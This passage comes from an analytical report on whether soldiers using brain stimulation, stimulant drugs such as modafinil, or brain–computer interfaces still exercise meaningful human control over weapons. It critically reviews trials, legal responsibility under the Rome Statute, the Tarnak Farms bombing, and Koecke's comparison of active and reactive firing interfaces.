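Some neuroscientists suspect that strengthening one brain function may weaken another, because the brain's energy is limited. *Limitations Associated with Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for Enhancement* (Duffy, Feltman and colleagues, 2024) tested for this trade-off in 27 well-rested soldiers. On three separate days, each soldier received half an hour of two-milliamp current with the anode over the left prefrontal cortex, the same current with the cathode there, or the sham. Neither the soldiers nor the testers knew which it was. The soldiers did the first four tests below during stimulation and the other three about an hour afterwards.

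| Test | Anode on the head | Cathode on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting patterns in a fast stream of digits | Men reacted faster | Women told targets apart better than with the anode |
| Checking symbols against a key | Faster and more accurate | Faster and more accurate |
| Repeating a string of digits | No change | Shorter strings |
| Ignoring a misleading word | No change | No change |
| Choosing between money now and more money later | Less patient | No change reported |
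| Stopping a response on a signal | No change | No change |
| Thinking of unusual uses for an object | No change | No change |

The gains were small. With the anode, men spotted patterns about 12 milliseconds faster, out of nearly half a second, and only when the digits came quickly. On the symbol test, the anode saved about 35 milliseconds on average out of 1.2 seconds, or 3 per cent. Women's average *d′* (how well they told targets from harmless items) was lower with the anode than with the sham (3.03 and 3.49), though Duffy and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. An air force should still want to know whether a setting chosen for men suits women, because all the pilots in the simulator were men, as were 16 of the 20 people in the Air Force's multitasking trial.

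The loss of patience attracted the most attention because Duffy and colleagues describe it as increased risk-taking. The soldiers chose between an imaginary sum of money now and a larger one later. Psychologists commonly describe such choices with the formula *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *V* is how much a sum *A* seems worth today if it will arrive in *D* days, and a higher *k* means less patience. The men's average *k* rose from 0.016 with the sham to 0.084 with the anode, while the women's hardly changed. If the men's figures are per day, a man with the average *k* would have valued 100 dollars due in a month at 68 dollars after the sham and 28 dollars after the current.

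This is weak evidence that tDCS makes soldiers reckless. The men's scores with the anode had a standard deviation of 0.243, nearly three times their average. The analysis included only 11 men, so one very impatient man could account for most of the rise, even after the researchers had removed five outliers. The test also measures a dislike of waiting, and none of the choices involved a gamble. Duffy and colleagues treat the result as secondary, note that the test's link to real-life impulsive behaviour is disputed, and point out that the stop-signal test showed no change. They also used a lenient statistical threshold, under which as many as a quarter of the effects they report, gains as well as losses, could be expected to be false.

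As with the planning software, a better test would be to plant faulty targets among sound ones. If stimulated operators approved more of the faulty targets than unstimulated operators did, commanders would have to ask who is responsible for an attack that the stimulation had made more likely.

### Larger trials and smaller effects

In 2019, Feltman and other colleagues reviewed 34 studies of tDCS relevant to military work and found that 26 reported some benefit. That count is generous because a trial with many measures counts as positive even if only one shows a benefit, so the trial in the Black Hawk simulator would qualify.

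The update, *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It covers 11 experiments published from 2019 onwards that used military personnel or military tasks. The reviewers saw some promise for multitasking and visual search, but no reliable effect on vigilance. Most of them work for defence laboratories in Australia, Britain and the United States, and one had led a trial under review, so they had reason to welcome positive results.

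The reviewers based their conclusion about vigilance on few results. Four of the studies used Mackworth's clock test. Two of these reported only brain scans, and the other two, one of them on vagus-nerve stimulation, found no effect. In another study, 12 Iranian military aviators did better at vigilance and visual search after tDCS, but the reviewers rated that study's risk of bias as high.

The evidence on visual search is more substantial. Blacker and colleagues (2020) trained 74 US service members over three sessions to find targets in radar images. Participants improved with training, but those who received the current improved no more than those who received sham stimulation. Willmot and colleagues (2023) gave 74 Australian soldiers tDCS or sham stimulation during a threat-detection task and also found no significant difference, although earlier trials on civilians had found a benefit.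 The one tDCS experiment in the review that found an improvement in multitasking had eight people in each group and came from the same Air Force laboratory as the 2016 trial.

Small early trials often make a benefit look larger than it is. With eight people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is larger than about 1.07 standard deviations. If the true benefit is 0.3 standard deviations, most small trials will find no significant benefit, and those that do will report one more than three times its true size. If journals and researchers prefer to publish successes, the early literature will look impressive until somebody runs a bigger trial.

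Seventy-four people are still too few to detect a small benefit reliably. Researchers need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, so the two larger trials can't rule out a slight improvement. They would almost certainly have detected a benefit as large as the Air Force's multitasking result, which was at least 1.4 standard deviations, but they used different tasks and stimulated different parts of the brain.

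### Why people respond differently

Chance doesn't explain all the variation. Van der Groen and colleagues cite research in which the effect of tDCS on decisions depended on the thickness of a person's prefrontal cortex. Willmot and colleagues (2024) found that people did not respond consistently when they received the current repeatedly, so an air force might not be able to tell from a single test which pilots would reliably benefit from the device.

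The effect of stimulation also depends on skill. In one experiment, tDCS made novice musicians' improvisations more creative but made experts' worse. Results from civilian volunteers may therefore exaggerate what highly trained pilots would gain, as with the drugs that the UK Ministry of Defence and its partners reviewed.

Moving one electrode may change whether stimulation helps or harms performance. Feltman and Kelley describe one experiment in which people reacted more slowly with the anode over the right parietal cortex and the cathode over the left. In another, with the cathode above the left eye instead, people became better at directing their attention. The two research groups used different tests, so electrode placement may not fully explain the difference.

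Designers also have to choose the current's strength, direction, duration and timing, among other settings. Ten settings with only three options each would give 59,049 combinations. Santander and colleagues (2024) pooled earlier studies in a statistical model to find the best combination of ten settings for each of five abilities, including vigilance and visual search. They could not find a reliable answer for any of the five, largely because the studies' methods differed so much.

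Finally, people may respond to the sensation instead of the current. NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024), a review by specialists from five countries, discusses this problem for magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil held near the head to induce currents in the brain. The coil clicks and vibrates, which can rouse a person and improve performance wherever the coil is pointed. The review notes that other methods have similar side effects. Five of Duffy's soldiers reported tingling with the anode and only one with the sham, and tingling might help someone who is nodding off. Still, only 12 of the 27 correctly identified their sham session, so they don't seem to have known which treatment they were getting.

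The NATO Science and Technology Organization recommends that researchers correct common weaknesses in method, study prolonged and repeated use, and take laboratory findings into the field. It considers magnetic stimulation better suited to training than to operations, because the equipment is bulky and needs a skilled technician.

### Alternating current and the vagus nerve

Some researchers have tried an alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second and may influence the brain's natural rhythms. Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people either this current or a sham. Those who received the current were faster and more accurate at the Stroop test, in which people must name the colour of a word's letters and ignore its meaning, but they were no better at withholding a response. When Wang and colleagues (2022) combined training in self-control with stimulation of the vagus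 nerve through the ear, people got better at withholding responses but not at the Stroop test. van der Groen and colleagues suggest that the two tests depend on different brain circuits, though with only one study of each kind, this is a guess.

The Air Force laboratory moved to stimulating the vagus nerve because its researchers suspected that tDCS works partly through the locus coeruleus, the brainstem cells that regulate wakefulness. Stimulating the vagus nerve is another way to reach those cells. A later scanning study found more blood flow in the locus coeruleus after three sessions of tDCS.

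In the laboratory's main trial of this method, 40 people stayed awake for 36 hours. Half received real stimulation at 7 p.m., after 13 hours awake, and the rest a sham. According to McIntire, the stimulated group's performance and mood held up for up to 14 hours. The benefit appeared on the multitasking test and a test of reaction time, but van der Groen and colleagues report none on the clock test or a test of working memory.

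McIntire also describes trials on military trainees. Students of Arabic who received the stimulation learned vocabulary 20 per cent faster. Among trainees learning to interpret drone video, the groups given real and sham stimulation differed significantly on one of two instructors' assessments, but that assessment covered only 17 people. In the trial on air traffic control trainees, the stimulated group's advantage in mood faded after about five days, because by then the other trainees had got over the stress of starting the course. The stimulated group also reported being more alert for as long as they used the device.

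She concludes that vagus-nerve stimulation can improve learning. The Arabic result best supports this and might interest an air force that wants to train operators sooner, but shortening their training doesn't make them decide faster.

### Restoring a tired operator and improving a rested one

To show that a device raises people above their normal level, researchers would first have to measure each person's best performance when rested and practised, then show that stimulation improves on it. Van der Groen and colleagues point out that most trials compare stimulation only with a sham, which can't distinguish raising people above their normal level from restoring performance they had lost. Suppose a pilot needs 20 seconds to check a target when rested and 26 after a night without sleep. If stimulation cuts her time after the sleepless night to 21 seconds, she is five seconds faster than with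 the sham but still one second slower than when rested.

The trials are easier to interpret when grouped by the state of the people in them:

| State | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Awake all night | Air Force, tDCS, 30 people | More signals detected, for about four hours |
| Awake all night | Air Force, vagus nerve, 40 people | Multitasking and mood held up, but no gain on the clock test |
| Rested, with little to do | Air Force, tDCS, 19 people | More signals detected |
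| Rested, with little to do | Army pilots, tDCS, 22 people | No gain in attention, but a better descent after the emergency |
| Rested and busy | Air Force, tDCS, 20 people | About 24 per cent more information handled |
| Rested and busy | US radar search, tDCS, 74 people | No gain |
| Rested and busy | Australian threat detection, tDCS, 74 people | No gain |

The evidence that stimulation helps is strongest for people who have missed a night's sleep, though both trials of such people are small and come from one laboratory. For rested people with little to do, the evidence is mixed. For rested people who are working hard, it depends on the Air Force's multitasking results, and the two larger trials give no reason to expect the same gain on other tasks. In the British and German planners' terms, stimulation looks more like optimisation than enhancement.

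That matters for machine speed, because even a rested pilot is too slow. If her drones propose a target every two seconds, and a proper check takes her 20 seconds when rested and 26 when tired, reversing her fatigue still leaves her with a tenth of the time she needs. The 3 per cent gain in Duffy's symbol test would save her only about a third of a second, even if it applied to all twelve seconds she spends working out what an object is.

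Stimulation could be more useful where designers have slowed the machine to a pace that a rested person can manage. A crew that can check three targets a minute in the afternoon may be too tired to do so at four in the morning, and a device that restored their usual performance would help keep their approval meaningful. If a relief crew is available, it would do the same with less uncertainty.

Regular use would also involve more sessions than most of the safety research has tested. Laboratory studies of repeated tDCS usually cover three to five sessions. In one trial, patients with depression had 21 sessions with no more side effects than a sham group, apart from redness and warmth or burning of the skin. A crew that used the device on every night shift would exceed 21 sessions in about a month. Feltman and Kelley nevertheless think tDCS may suit tired aircrew better than caffeine, which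 can disrupt their sleep hours later, or modafinil, which can cause nausea and headaches. However, armed forces know far more about the effects of both drugs on duty, because aircrew have used them for years.

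## Whether a decision made on a stimulant counts as human control

American, Indian, Singaporean and Dutch military pilots can legally take modafinil when they are short of sleep and must keep flying, according to Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*. A sleep-deprived pilot who takes modafinil and approves a target is in the loop, but whether her approval amounts to meaningful human control depends on the usual conditions: accurate information, time to act on it, a way to intervene, and a person who can be held accountable. A stimulant may affect each condition differently.

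### Information the operator would otherwise miss

A stimulant can keep a pilot awake enough to read what the drones send, though it gives her no new information about a target. Van Cutsem and colleagues tested this on 11 Belgian Air Force student pilots, who stayed awake for two nights, ten days apart. On one night they took 400 milligrams of modafinil in two doses. On the other they took a placebo, which the researchers had told them was slow-release caffeine. Every few hours they took a ten-minute test in which they pressed a key whenever a signal appeared, about 100 times. At 4 a.m. they missed or responded late to an average of 12 signals with the placebo and 3 with modafinil.

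All 11 participants correctly guessed which night they had taken modafinil, so expectation may explain part of the difference. Still, the gain in their ability to notice things was large, and operators can act on a warning only if they notice it.

Noticing a signal takes much less judgement than deciding what it means. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35 a harder task, the knapsack problem. Each person had to choose the most valuable combination of items that stayed within a weight limit. The obvious method, repeatedly adding the item with the most value for its weight, often fails. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, one item weighs 6 and is worth £12, and two others weigh 5 each and are worth £9 each. The first item has the most value for its weight but leaves no room for either of the others, so the best choice is the other two,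 worth £18 together.

Each volunteer attended four sessions, at least a week apart, and at each one took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which. In each session, the volunteers attempted eight problems twice, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

| Compared with placebo | Methylphenidate | Dextroamphetamine | Modafinil |
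|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time per attempt | 29 s | 19 s | 9 s (not significant) |
| Extra moves of items in or out | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Value gained per move | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The extra work did not improve people's choices. They found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their choices fell on the drugs by about 0.3 per cent of the best possible value.

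Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased effort but reduced its quality. Their main measure, the value gained per move, somewhat exaggerates the loss. Someone who reaches 90 per cent of the best value in 10 moves gains 9 points a move, and someone who takes 17 moves gains 5.3, although their answers are equally good. The first full load each person put together is better evidence. On the drugs, it shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that people had begun to search less systematically.

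In the knapsack trial, people who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, while those who gained less than average on the placebo tended to gain more on the drugs. The British and German planners noted a similar pattern in drugs that improve thinking, and *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of cognitive enhancement, reports it for modafinil. But the trial's individual results are hard to interpret, because people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, although the two drugs are thought to act on the brain in similar ways.

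The task resembles part of the pilot's job. If she has 40 seconds and five proposals that need different amounts of checking, choosing which to check is a small knapsack problem, though recognising an airliner is not. The volunteers were also not short of sleep, so the trial is evidence against giving stimulants to rested operators but is less informative about exhausted ones. Its most useful finding for an air force may be that standard tests of reaction time, working memory and planning did not predict how the drugs would affect a person's performance on the harder problems. A pilot on a stimulant could therefore pass those tests and still choose her targets less carefully.

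### Knowing how well one is doing

An operator also needs accurate information about herself. If she knows she is struggling, she can slow down, ask a colleague or refuse to approve the target.

*Self-Monitoring Cognitive Performance During Sleep-Deprivation* (Baranski and Pigeau, 1997) compared volunteers' actual performance with their own assessments of it. The volunteers worked through 64 hours without sleep, making visual judgements and doing difficult mental addition. They took 300 milligrams of modafinil, 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine or a placebo. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (Pigeau, Naitoh and colleagues, 1995) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 41 military volunteers.

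The placebo group's performance fell sharply, but people in it still judged their performance about as accurately as before. The dextroamphetamine group also judged their performance accurately. The modafinil group overestimated theirs, especially two to four hours after taking the drug.

Overconfidence can do harm even when a drug improves performance. Suppose the pilot must refer a target to a second officer whenever she is less than 90 per cent sure. Exhausted, she judges 70 per cent of difficult targets correctly and feels 70 per cent sure, so she refers them all. On modafinil she judges 80 per cent correctly and feels 90 per cent sure, so she decides them all herself. Her judgement has improved, but she now gets 20 of every 100 difficult targets wrong with no second officer to check her decisions.

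Later studies mostly support the earlier result, but less strongly. Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004) followed it up in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, and Van Cutsem and colleagues describe the outcome in rested people as only a trend towards mild overconfidence. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, 16 people drove a simulator after a night without sleep. Modafinil improved some aspects of their driving, but the researchers warned that it might also make drivers overconfident.

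The Belgian student pilots predicted their score before each test. Their predictions had a weak but real correlation with their reaction times on the placebo, but none on modafinil. Van Cutsem and colleagues interpret this as overestimation, though a missing correlation shows only that the predictions were uninformative, not that they were too high. They also note that scores varied much less on modafinil, leaving less variation to predict, and cite one earlier study that found no effect on confidence.

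The evidence justifies checking for overconfidence in anyone who takes modafinil on duty, but it does not show how often that overconfidence would change a decision. In the one direct comparison of the two drugs, dextroamphetamine did not cause overconfidence.

### Time and the power to intervene

A stimulant may make the pilot take longer to decide, and it doesn't give her any more time. People given stimulants in the knapsack trial spent longer on each problem. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* cites an experiment in which a single dose of modafinil slowed healthy volunteers' responses on tests of decision-making and planning. Longer thought is welcome if the pilot has a minute for each target, but a drug that makes her more thorough can't help if she has only two seconds.

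A stimulant doesn't change the weapon's controls, so an operator who takes one can still refuse a target or call off an attack, but it may change how readily she doubts herself. At each test, Van Cutsem and colleagues asked the student pilots whether they were safe to fly. Seven of the 11 answered no at least once on the placebo, compared with four on modafinil. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The pilots were more alert on modafinil, so they may have been right to feel safer, but nobody tested their flying. An air force that relies on tired pilots to ground themselves would need to know whether a stimulant makes them less likely to do so when they should.

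### Wolfendale on responsibility

The last condition is that someone must be answerable for the attack. Wolfendale (2008), in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, argues that some drugs could make a soldier unable to meet this condition. On her account, morally responsible people can reflect on their options and act on what they conclude. She objects to drugs that seriously impair a soldier's ability to understand reasons or control what he does, but not to coffee, which alters mood and attention without removing either ability.

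Wolfendale's main example is propranolol, a heart drug that researchers have studied as a way to prevent traumatic memories. In one experiment, people who took it before hearing a distressing story later remembered the details but felt little about them. In another, it made people less aware of possible losses when they gambled. Wolfendale thinks emotions help people notice what matters morally, so a soldier with dulled emotions might not give proper weight to the presence of civilians.

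Wolfendale also worries that a soldier who killed while a drug had radically altered his experience might later remember the killing as if someone else had done it. She calls this dissociation. He could not feel remorse for the killing or learn from it, because he would not regard the act as his own. Dissociation would harm the soldier, and armed forces would lose one of the ways people come to behave better.

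Wolfendale argues that letting commanders take responsibility in place of their soldiers is not a general solution, because superiors sometimes give unlawful orders, which soldiers must be able to recognise and refuse. She also does not think that soldiers can be blamed for agreeing to take a drug, since they may lose their careers if they refuse.

The argument is convincing for a drug that has these effects, but there is little evidence that an ordinary dose of a stimulant has them. The soldiers Wolfendale quotes on dissociation experienced it without drugs. Her evidence about amphetamines consists mainly of claims that they contributed to friendly-fire incidents in Afghanistan. Baranski and Pigeau found that people on dextroamphetamine could still assess their own work, which is some evidence against the idea that the drug detaches people from what they are doing.

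### The exhausted alternative

Defenders of stimulants compare the medicated operator with an exhausted one. *Sola dosis facit venenum*, an article on the ethics of improving soldiers, argues that combatants must be brought to their biological peak to be able to make lawful and morally justifiable decisions. If fatigue takes away a pilot's ability to follow an argument or notice a warning, a drug that restores it makes her more responsible for what she does.

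Wolfendale's own account supports this reply. She includes extreme stress among the conditions that can temporarily exempt a person from responsibility, and a pilot who has been awake for 30 hours may come close to it. The reply also fits the drug evidence. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* reports that modafinil does much more to preserve attention, memory and planning in sleep-deprived people than to improve them in rested ones. It also reports that repeated doses do not prevent a decline over a long period without sleep, so the reply becomes weaker with each sleepless night.

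It also assumes that the pilot has to fly. If a rested colleague is available, the commander can send them instead, which is better than sending an exhausted pilot or one on a stimulant. An air force that plans its missions around stimulants can't justify the drugs by the exhaustion, because it chose to cause that exhaustion.

### Criminal responsibility and the ordered pill

Criminal courts ask whether the accused is criminally responsible, which is a narrower question than Wolfendale's. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016), in *Soldier 2.0*, examine it under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The treaty normally requires proof that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. The war crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires a person to direct the attack at them intentionally. A pilot who honestly mistook an airliner for a bomber would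 probably not have committed that crime, whether or not the pilot had taken a stimulant.

If she did act intentionally, intoxication could excuse her only if it destroyed, rather than just impaired, her capacity to understand what she was doing, to see that it was unlawful, or to control it. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner think a more likely argument at trial is that a drug substantially diminished her mental capacity, which could reduce her sentence but would not acquit her. Chatham House, a British research institute, summarises the rule as an exemption for people who became intoxicated involuntarily, which makes the defence sound much easier than it is.

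The treaty also denies the defence to people who became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime as a result. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt whether a soldier can take an enhancement drug voluntarily in a military hierarchy. A consent form for US Air Force pilots stated that the service might ground them for "safety reasons" if they refused to carry dextroamphetamine. The doubt is reasonable but would seldom decide a case, because a pilot who takes a prescribed dose has little reason to expect that she will commit a crime, and so the exception would not usually apply to her. Her defence would fail because she still knew what she was doing.

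The state that issued the drug remains responsible for what its soldiers do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner identify a possible gap for violations that require a specific intent, such as genocide. If a drug had destroyed the soldiers' ability to form that intent, it might be impossible to show that the state had committed the violation.

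Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner do not discuss the commander's criminal liability separately, but the Rome Statute covers it in two ways. A commander is liable for crimes by troops under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. She is also liable if she commits a crime through another person, even one who can't be held criminally responsible, so she would still be liable if she drugged soldiers into committing an atrocity and they were incapable of intent. Neither rule fits a commander who gives a tired pilot an ordinary dose if the pilot then makes an honest mistake. Her own country's military law would determine her share of the blame.

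A weapons review would not necessarily examine the stimulant beforehand either. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say that a drug given to a state's own troops is clearly not a weapon, because it does not itself injure the enemy. A state would have to review the drug only if its use became an integral part of how units fight.

### The Tarnak Farms bombing

American military authorities faced a defence based on amphetamine use after an incident on 17 April 2002. That night two F-16 pilots, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard, saw gunfire near Kandahar in Afghanistan. It came from Canadian soldiers training at the Tarnak Farms range. Chatham House says the pilots were returning from a ten-hour patrol.

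Air Force Magazine's *“Friendly Fire” Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004), a collection of its reports on the case, describes what followed. Schmidt asked permission to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to stand by. He then said he was "rolling in self-defense" and about five seconds later announced that he had released a 500-pound bomb. The bomb killed four Canadians and injured eight. Thirty-eight seconds after his self-defence call, a radio message warned the pilots of friendly forces at Kandahar.

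Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine before the mission. At a military hearing in 2003, their lawyers suggested that the drug had impaired their judgement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilots May Not Face Military Trial in Canadians’ Deaths*. The lawyers also blamed poor communication within the Air Force. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner add that the pilots said they had felt pressured to take the pills because they feared losing their place on the mission if they refused.

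A joint American and Canadian board had already found that both pilots were at fault and that failings in their chain of command were a contributing cause. The final investigation report concluded that other F-16 pilots would have climbed and left the area. The Air Force charged both men with involuntary manslaughter and assault, but the officer who conducted the hearing recommended against a court-martial. Umbach received a reprimand for failures of leadership and retired. Schmidt first demanded a court-martial to clear his name, then agreed to a disciplinary hearing before a general. In July 2004 the general found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. The general's published reasons were that Schmidt had disregarded an order, the rules of engagement and basic flight discipline.

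There was no court-martial, so no military court ruled on the amphetamine defence. But the outcome shows that the Air Force was prepared to hold a medicated pilot answerable for his decision. As for the other conditions of human control, Schmidt had the means to hold his fire and could have gained time by climbing, but he lacked information. A separate Canadian board found that neither pilot knew about the exercise.

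Chatham House doubts that anyone will ever fully establish what part the drug played, because investigators would have to know what Schmidt would have done without it. After a patrol that long, he might have acted more slowly and cautiously, or he might have been more tired and made the same mistake.

### Electrical stimulation

An electrical current, like a stimulant, might change how carefully the pilot reaches her decision, though it adds nothing to the decision's content. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic, while stimulating another area did the opposite. Caution might suffer in a similar way, since Duffy and colleagues found that men became less patient, but the evidence is weak. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner suggest that courts might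 treat other enhancements as they treat intoxicating drugs if the effect on the mind were the same. No trial of tDCS on soldiers has come close to destroying anyone's understanding or self-control, so an operator who used it would remain criminally responsible.

### When the decision would count

A stimulated operator's decision should count as human control if she could have made it properly when rested and the stimulant brings her close to that state. This requires a pace that a rested person can manage and a test beforehand, with the same drug and dose, on realistic targets that include some faulty ones. She should rate her confidence in each answer so the testers can see whether she still knows when she is likely to be wrong. Van Cutsem and colleagues also recommend trying modafinil before using it at work, partly because its effect on reaction time varied so much between people.

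The operator must be free to refuse the drug without losing her post, and to say later in a shift that she is no longer fit to decide. The commander should record why no rested person was available and answer for the choice to use an operator on a stimulant, even if the operator answers for the attack. For several hours after the operator takes modafinil, a second person should check difficult cases whether or not she asks for help.

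The frigate's officer must decide at 06:00 whether to let the gun keep firing without approval. He could meet all these requirements even after a sleepless night and a dose of modafinil. He has time to look at the traffic in the strait and wake the captain if he is unsure. The pilot would fail the first requirement no matter how alert the drug made her, because she has only two seconds for each target.

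## Whether a decision made through a brain–computer interface counts as human control

An operator who has taken modafinil still presses the control herself. With a brain–computer interface, a computer has to infer her intention from her brain signals, so both of them shape the order. Whether the order counts as hers depends on which signals the computer reads and what it is allowed to do with them.

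In *Merging man and machine*, a 2025 legal analysis in the International Review of the Red Cross, Denise Koecke compares two hypothetical ways of firing a gun through a brain–computer interface. She concludes that armed forces could lawfully use one but not the other. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, calls the military use of these interfaces an "impending reality". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is more cautious in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025). It describes the field as being at a very early stage, with much of the research still in laboratories, but considers the control of uncrewed vehicles one of the most likely uses.

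### Two ways to fire a gun

In both of Koecke's designs, a soldier with a brain implant controls an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and an all-round camera.

In Mode A, the operator finds a target through the camera and decides to attack it. He then imagines pressing a button with his right hand, and the computer detects the brain activity and fires. This is an *active* interface because he produces the signal on purpose. It saves only a little time, since he still has to decide.

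Like Noll's neuroweapon, Mode B uses a reactive interface. The computer shows the soldier a new image of the vehicle's surroundings every 200 to 500 milliseconds, and he looks for lawful targets. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees one, his brain responds, and the computer fires as soon as it detects the response. On Koecke's account, this happens before the soldier is aware of the target. He can disconnect himself at any time, but he can't stop a shot that the computer has already ordered.

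Some neuroscientists think such responses accompany awareness rather than precede it. If they are right, the soldier might know what he was looking at as the gun fired. That would give him no more control over the shot, because he would still have no time to act on what he knew.

### Whether the soldier becomes a weapon

States have to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, so Koecke asks whether the connected soldier is one of these. In 2013, Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* asked why an enhancement should need a weapons review if it typically affects only its user. The same year, Maxwell Mehlman, Patrick Lin and Keith Abney pointed out that robots are clearly weapons, but that nobody can say when a part-human, part-machine soldier becomes one. According to Moulin's *No More Humans?*, they suggested that it would be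 simpler to count all humans as weapons.

In 2018 the lawyers Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja argued, in passages that Moulin quotes, that an enhanced soldier is not a weapon as long as he can exercise free will. He could become one only if the technology turned him into an automaton or a body that someone else controlled remotely. Koecke agrees. If surgeons fused a gun to a soldier's hand, the gun would be the weapon and he would still be a soldier. Even in Mode B, where his brain works rather like a computer, he uses his own knowledge of combat and can end the connection.

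Chircop and Liivoja have the better argument. Even if nobody can say exactly where the line between a person and a weapon falls, a soldier who can refuse to fire is still a person using a weapon. The label also matters in practice, because the law protects soldiers who surrender and does not protect weapons in this way. Gielas worries that armed forces and their enemies may come to regard people with implants as components or "platforms".

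Koecke does think the soldier becomes part of a weapon system. She adopts the lawyer Michael Schmitt's definition, which includes the weapon and all the equipment, services and personnel it needs to function. Anyone who captures a rifle can fire it, but the gun in her example works only with the connected soldier, whose brain serves as its button in Mode A and as its button and processor in Mode B. He is therefore part of a means of warfare, but he also remains a combatant, with a combatant's rights and duties. The title of Carolyn Sharp's *Cognitively Enhanced Humans as Both Warfighters and Weapons* (2022) describes such humans as weapons themselves, rather than as parts of one.

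The comparison with a captured rifle doesn't settle whether the soldier is part of the weapon system. A fingerprint lock can stop a thief from firing a pistol without making the owner part of the pistol. And if a weapon system includes everyone it needs, the crew of an ordinary howitzer is part of one too. Chircop and Liivoja count a soldier as part of the system if his electrodes are surgically implanted, because they are then hard to separate from him. But by that test, a soldier wearing a removable cap of electrodes would not be part of the system, even if the computer read the same signals and fired in the same way.

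The case for a weapons review doesn't depend on settling this question. Koecke imagines a machine gun in a soldier's hands, then the same gun spinning on top of a vehicle that someone is driving blind. Lawyers should judge the two weapons differently even though the bullets are identical. By the same reasoning, they should review the images the soldier sees, the program that decodes his brain signals and the rule that makes the gun fire, however they classify the soldier. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, similarly focus on what an interface does, so an interface that influences decisions to attack may need a weapons review, while one that only monitors a soldier's health may not.

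States could still reach different answers. Moulin reports that the United States and Germany define "means of warfare" broadly, while Britain takes the term to mean much the same as "weapons". Israel has raised the possibility of reviewing brain interfaces. In *Means Methods and Machines* (2026), Mahaseth was still asking how the duty applies to an instrument that is partly human.

A soldier with an implant also needs a way to surrender, since he can't lay it down like a rifle. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest giving him an off switch. He would tell his captors about the implant and show them that he could no longer use it as a weapon, and they would check that it wasn't transmitting. Lubell and Al-Khateeb expect this check to be the hardest part to arrange, because armed forces will want to keep their devices secret.

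### Why the active interface passes

To be lawful, a weapon must allow its user to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Koecke borrows an example from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near soldiers. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A, the soldier can wait and watch before firing. Koecke concludes that the soldier can obey the law as well as the operator of any other remote-controlled gun.

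This assumes that the computer reads the soldier's intention correctly. Gielas points out that the decoding program adds a source of doubt. After an accidental killing, investigators would have to work out whether the soldier meant to fire, the device broke down or the program misread his intention.

Even rare misreadings would matter. Suppose the computer checks four times a second whether the soldier is imagining the button press, and wrongly detects the press once in every 10,000 checks. It makes 14,400 checks an hour, so the gun would fire by mistake about three times every two hours. The soldier might also imagine the press while he was still considering whether to fire.

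A safety catch that the soldier released by hand after choosing a target would prevent most of these accidents, but it would use up some of the time the interface saved. Mode A should therefore pass a review only if testers have measured how often it fires when the soldier doesn't intend it to. The Red Cross guide that Koecke follows already includes the reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism among the factors reviewers should consider.

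### Why the reactive interface fails

In Mode B, the soldier's brain might respond to the goatherd's rifle, and the weapon would kill him before anyone had considered that he might be carrying it to protect his goats from wolves. Koecke cites a 2017 experiment in which people looked at rapid images and had to engage anyone carrying a gun and spare anyone who wasn't. The median error rate was between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. These figures understate the difficulty, because the goatherd was carrying a gun and would have counted as a correct target.

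Koecke uses meaningful human control to decide how much control the soldier needs. The term is her shorthand for whether a soldier who intends to obey the law can be reasonably sure that his weapon will operate lawfully.

She considers two standards. Under an out-of-the-loop standard, testing would be enough. The soldier would use Mode B in a simulation, then review the same scenes consciously. If his considered judgements nearly always matched his brain's first responses, his commanders could rely on those responses in battle. Under an on-the-loop standard, he must also be able to supervise the system during an attack and stop it. She doesn't consider an in-the-loop standard separately, because every command in Mode B comes from the soldier, consciously or not.

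Koecke chooses the on-the-loop standard because Additional Protocol I requires all feasible precautions and constant care to spare civilians. A test before deployment is not constant care, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution. Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a machine might choose targets better than a person, but she thinks this argument fails for Mode B because the same soldier would do at least as well in Mode A.

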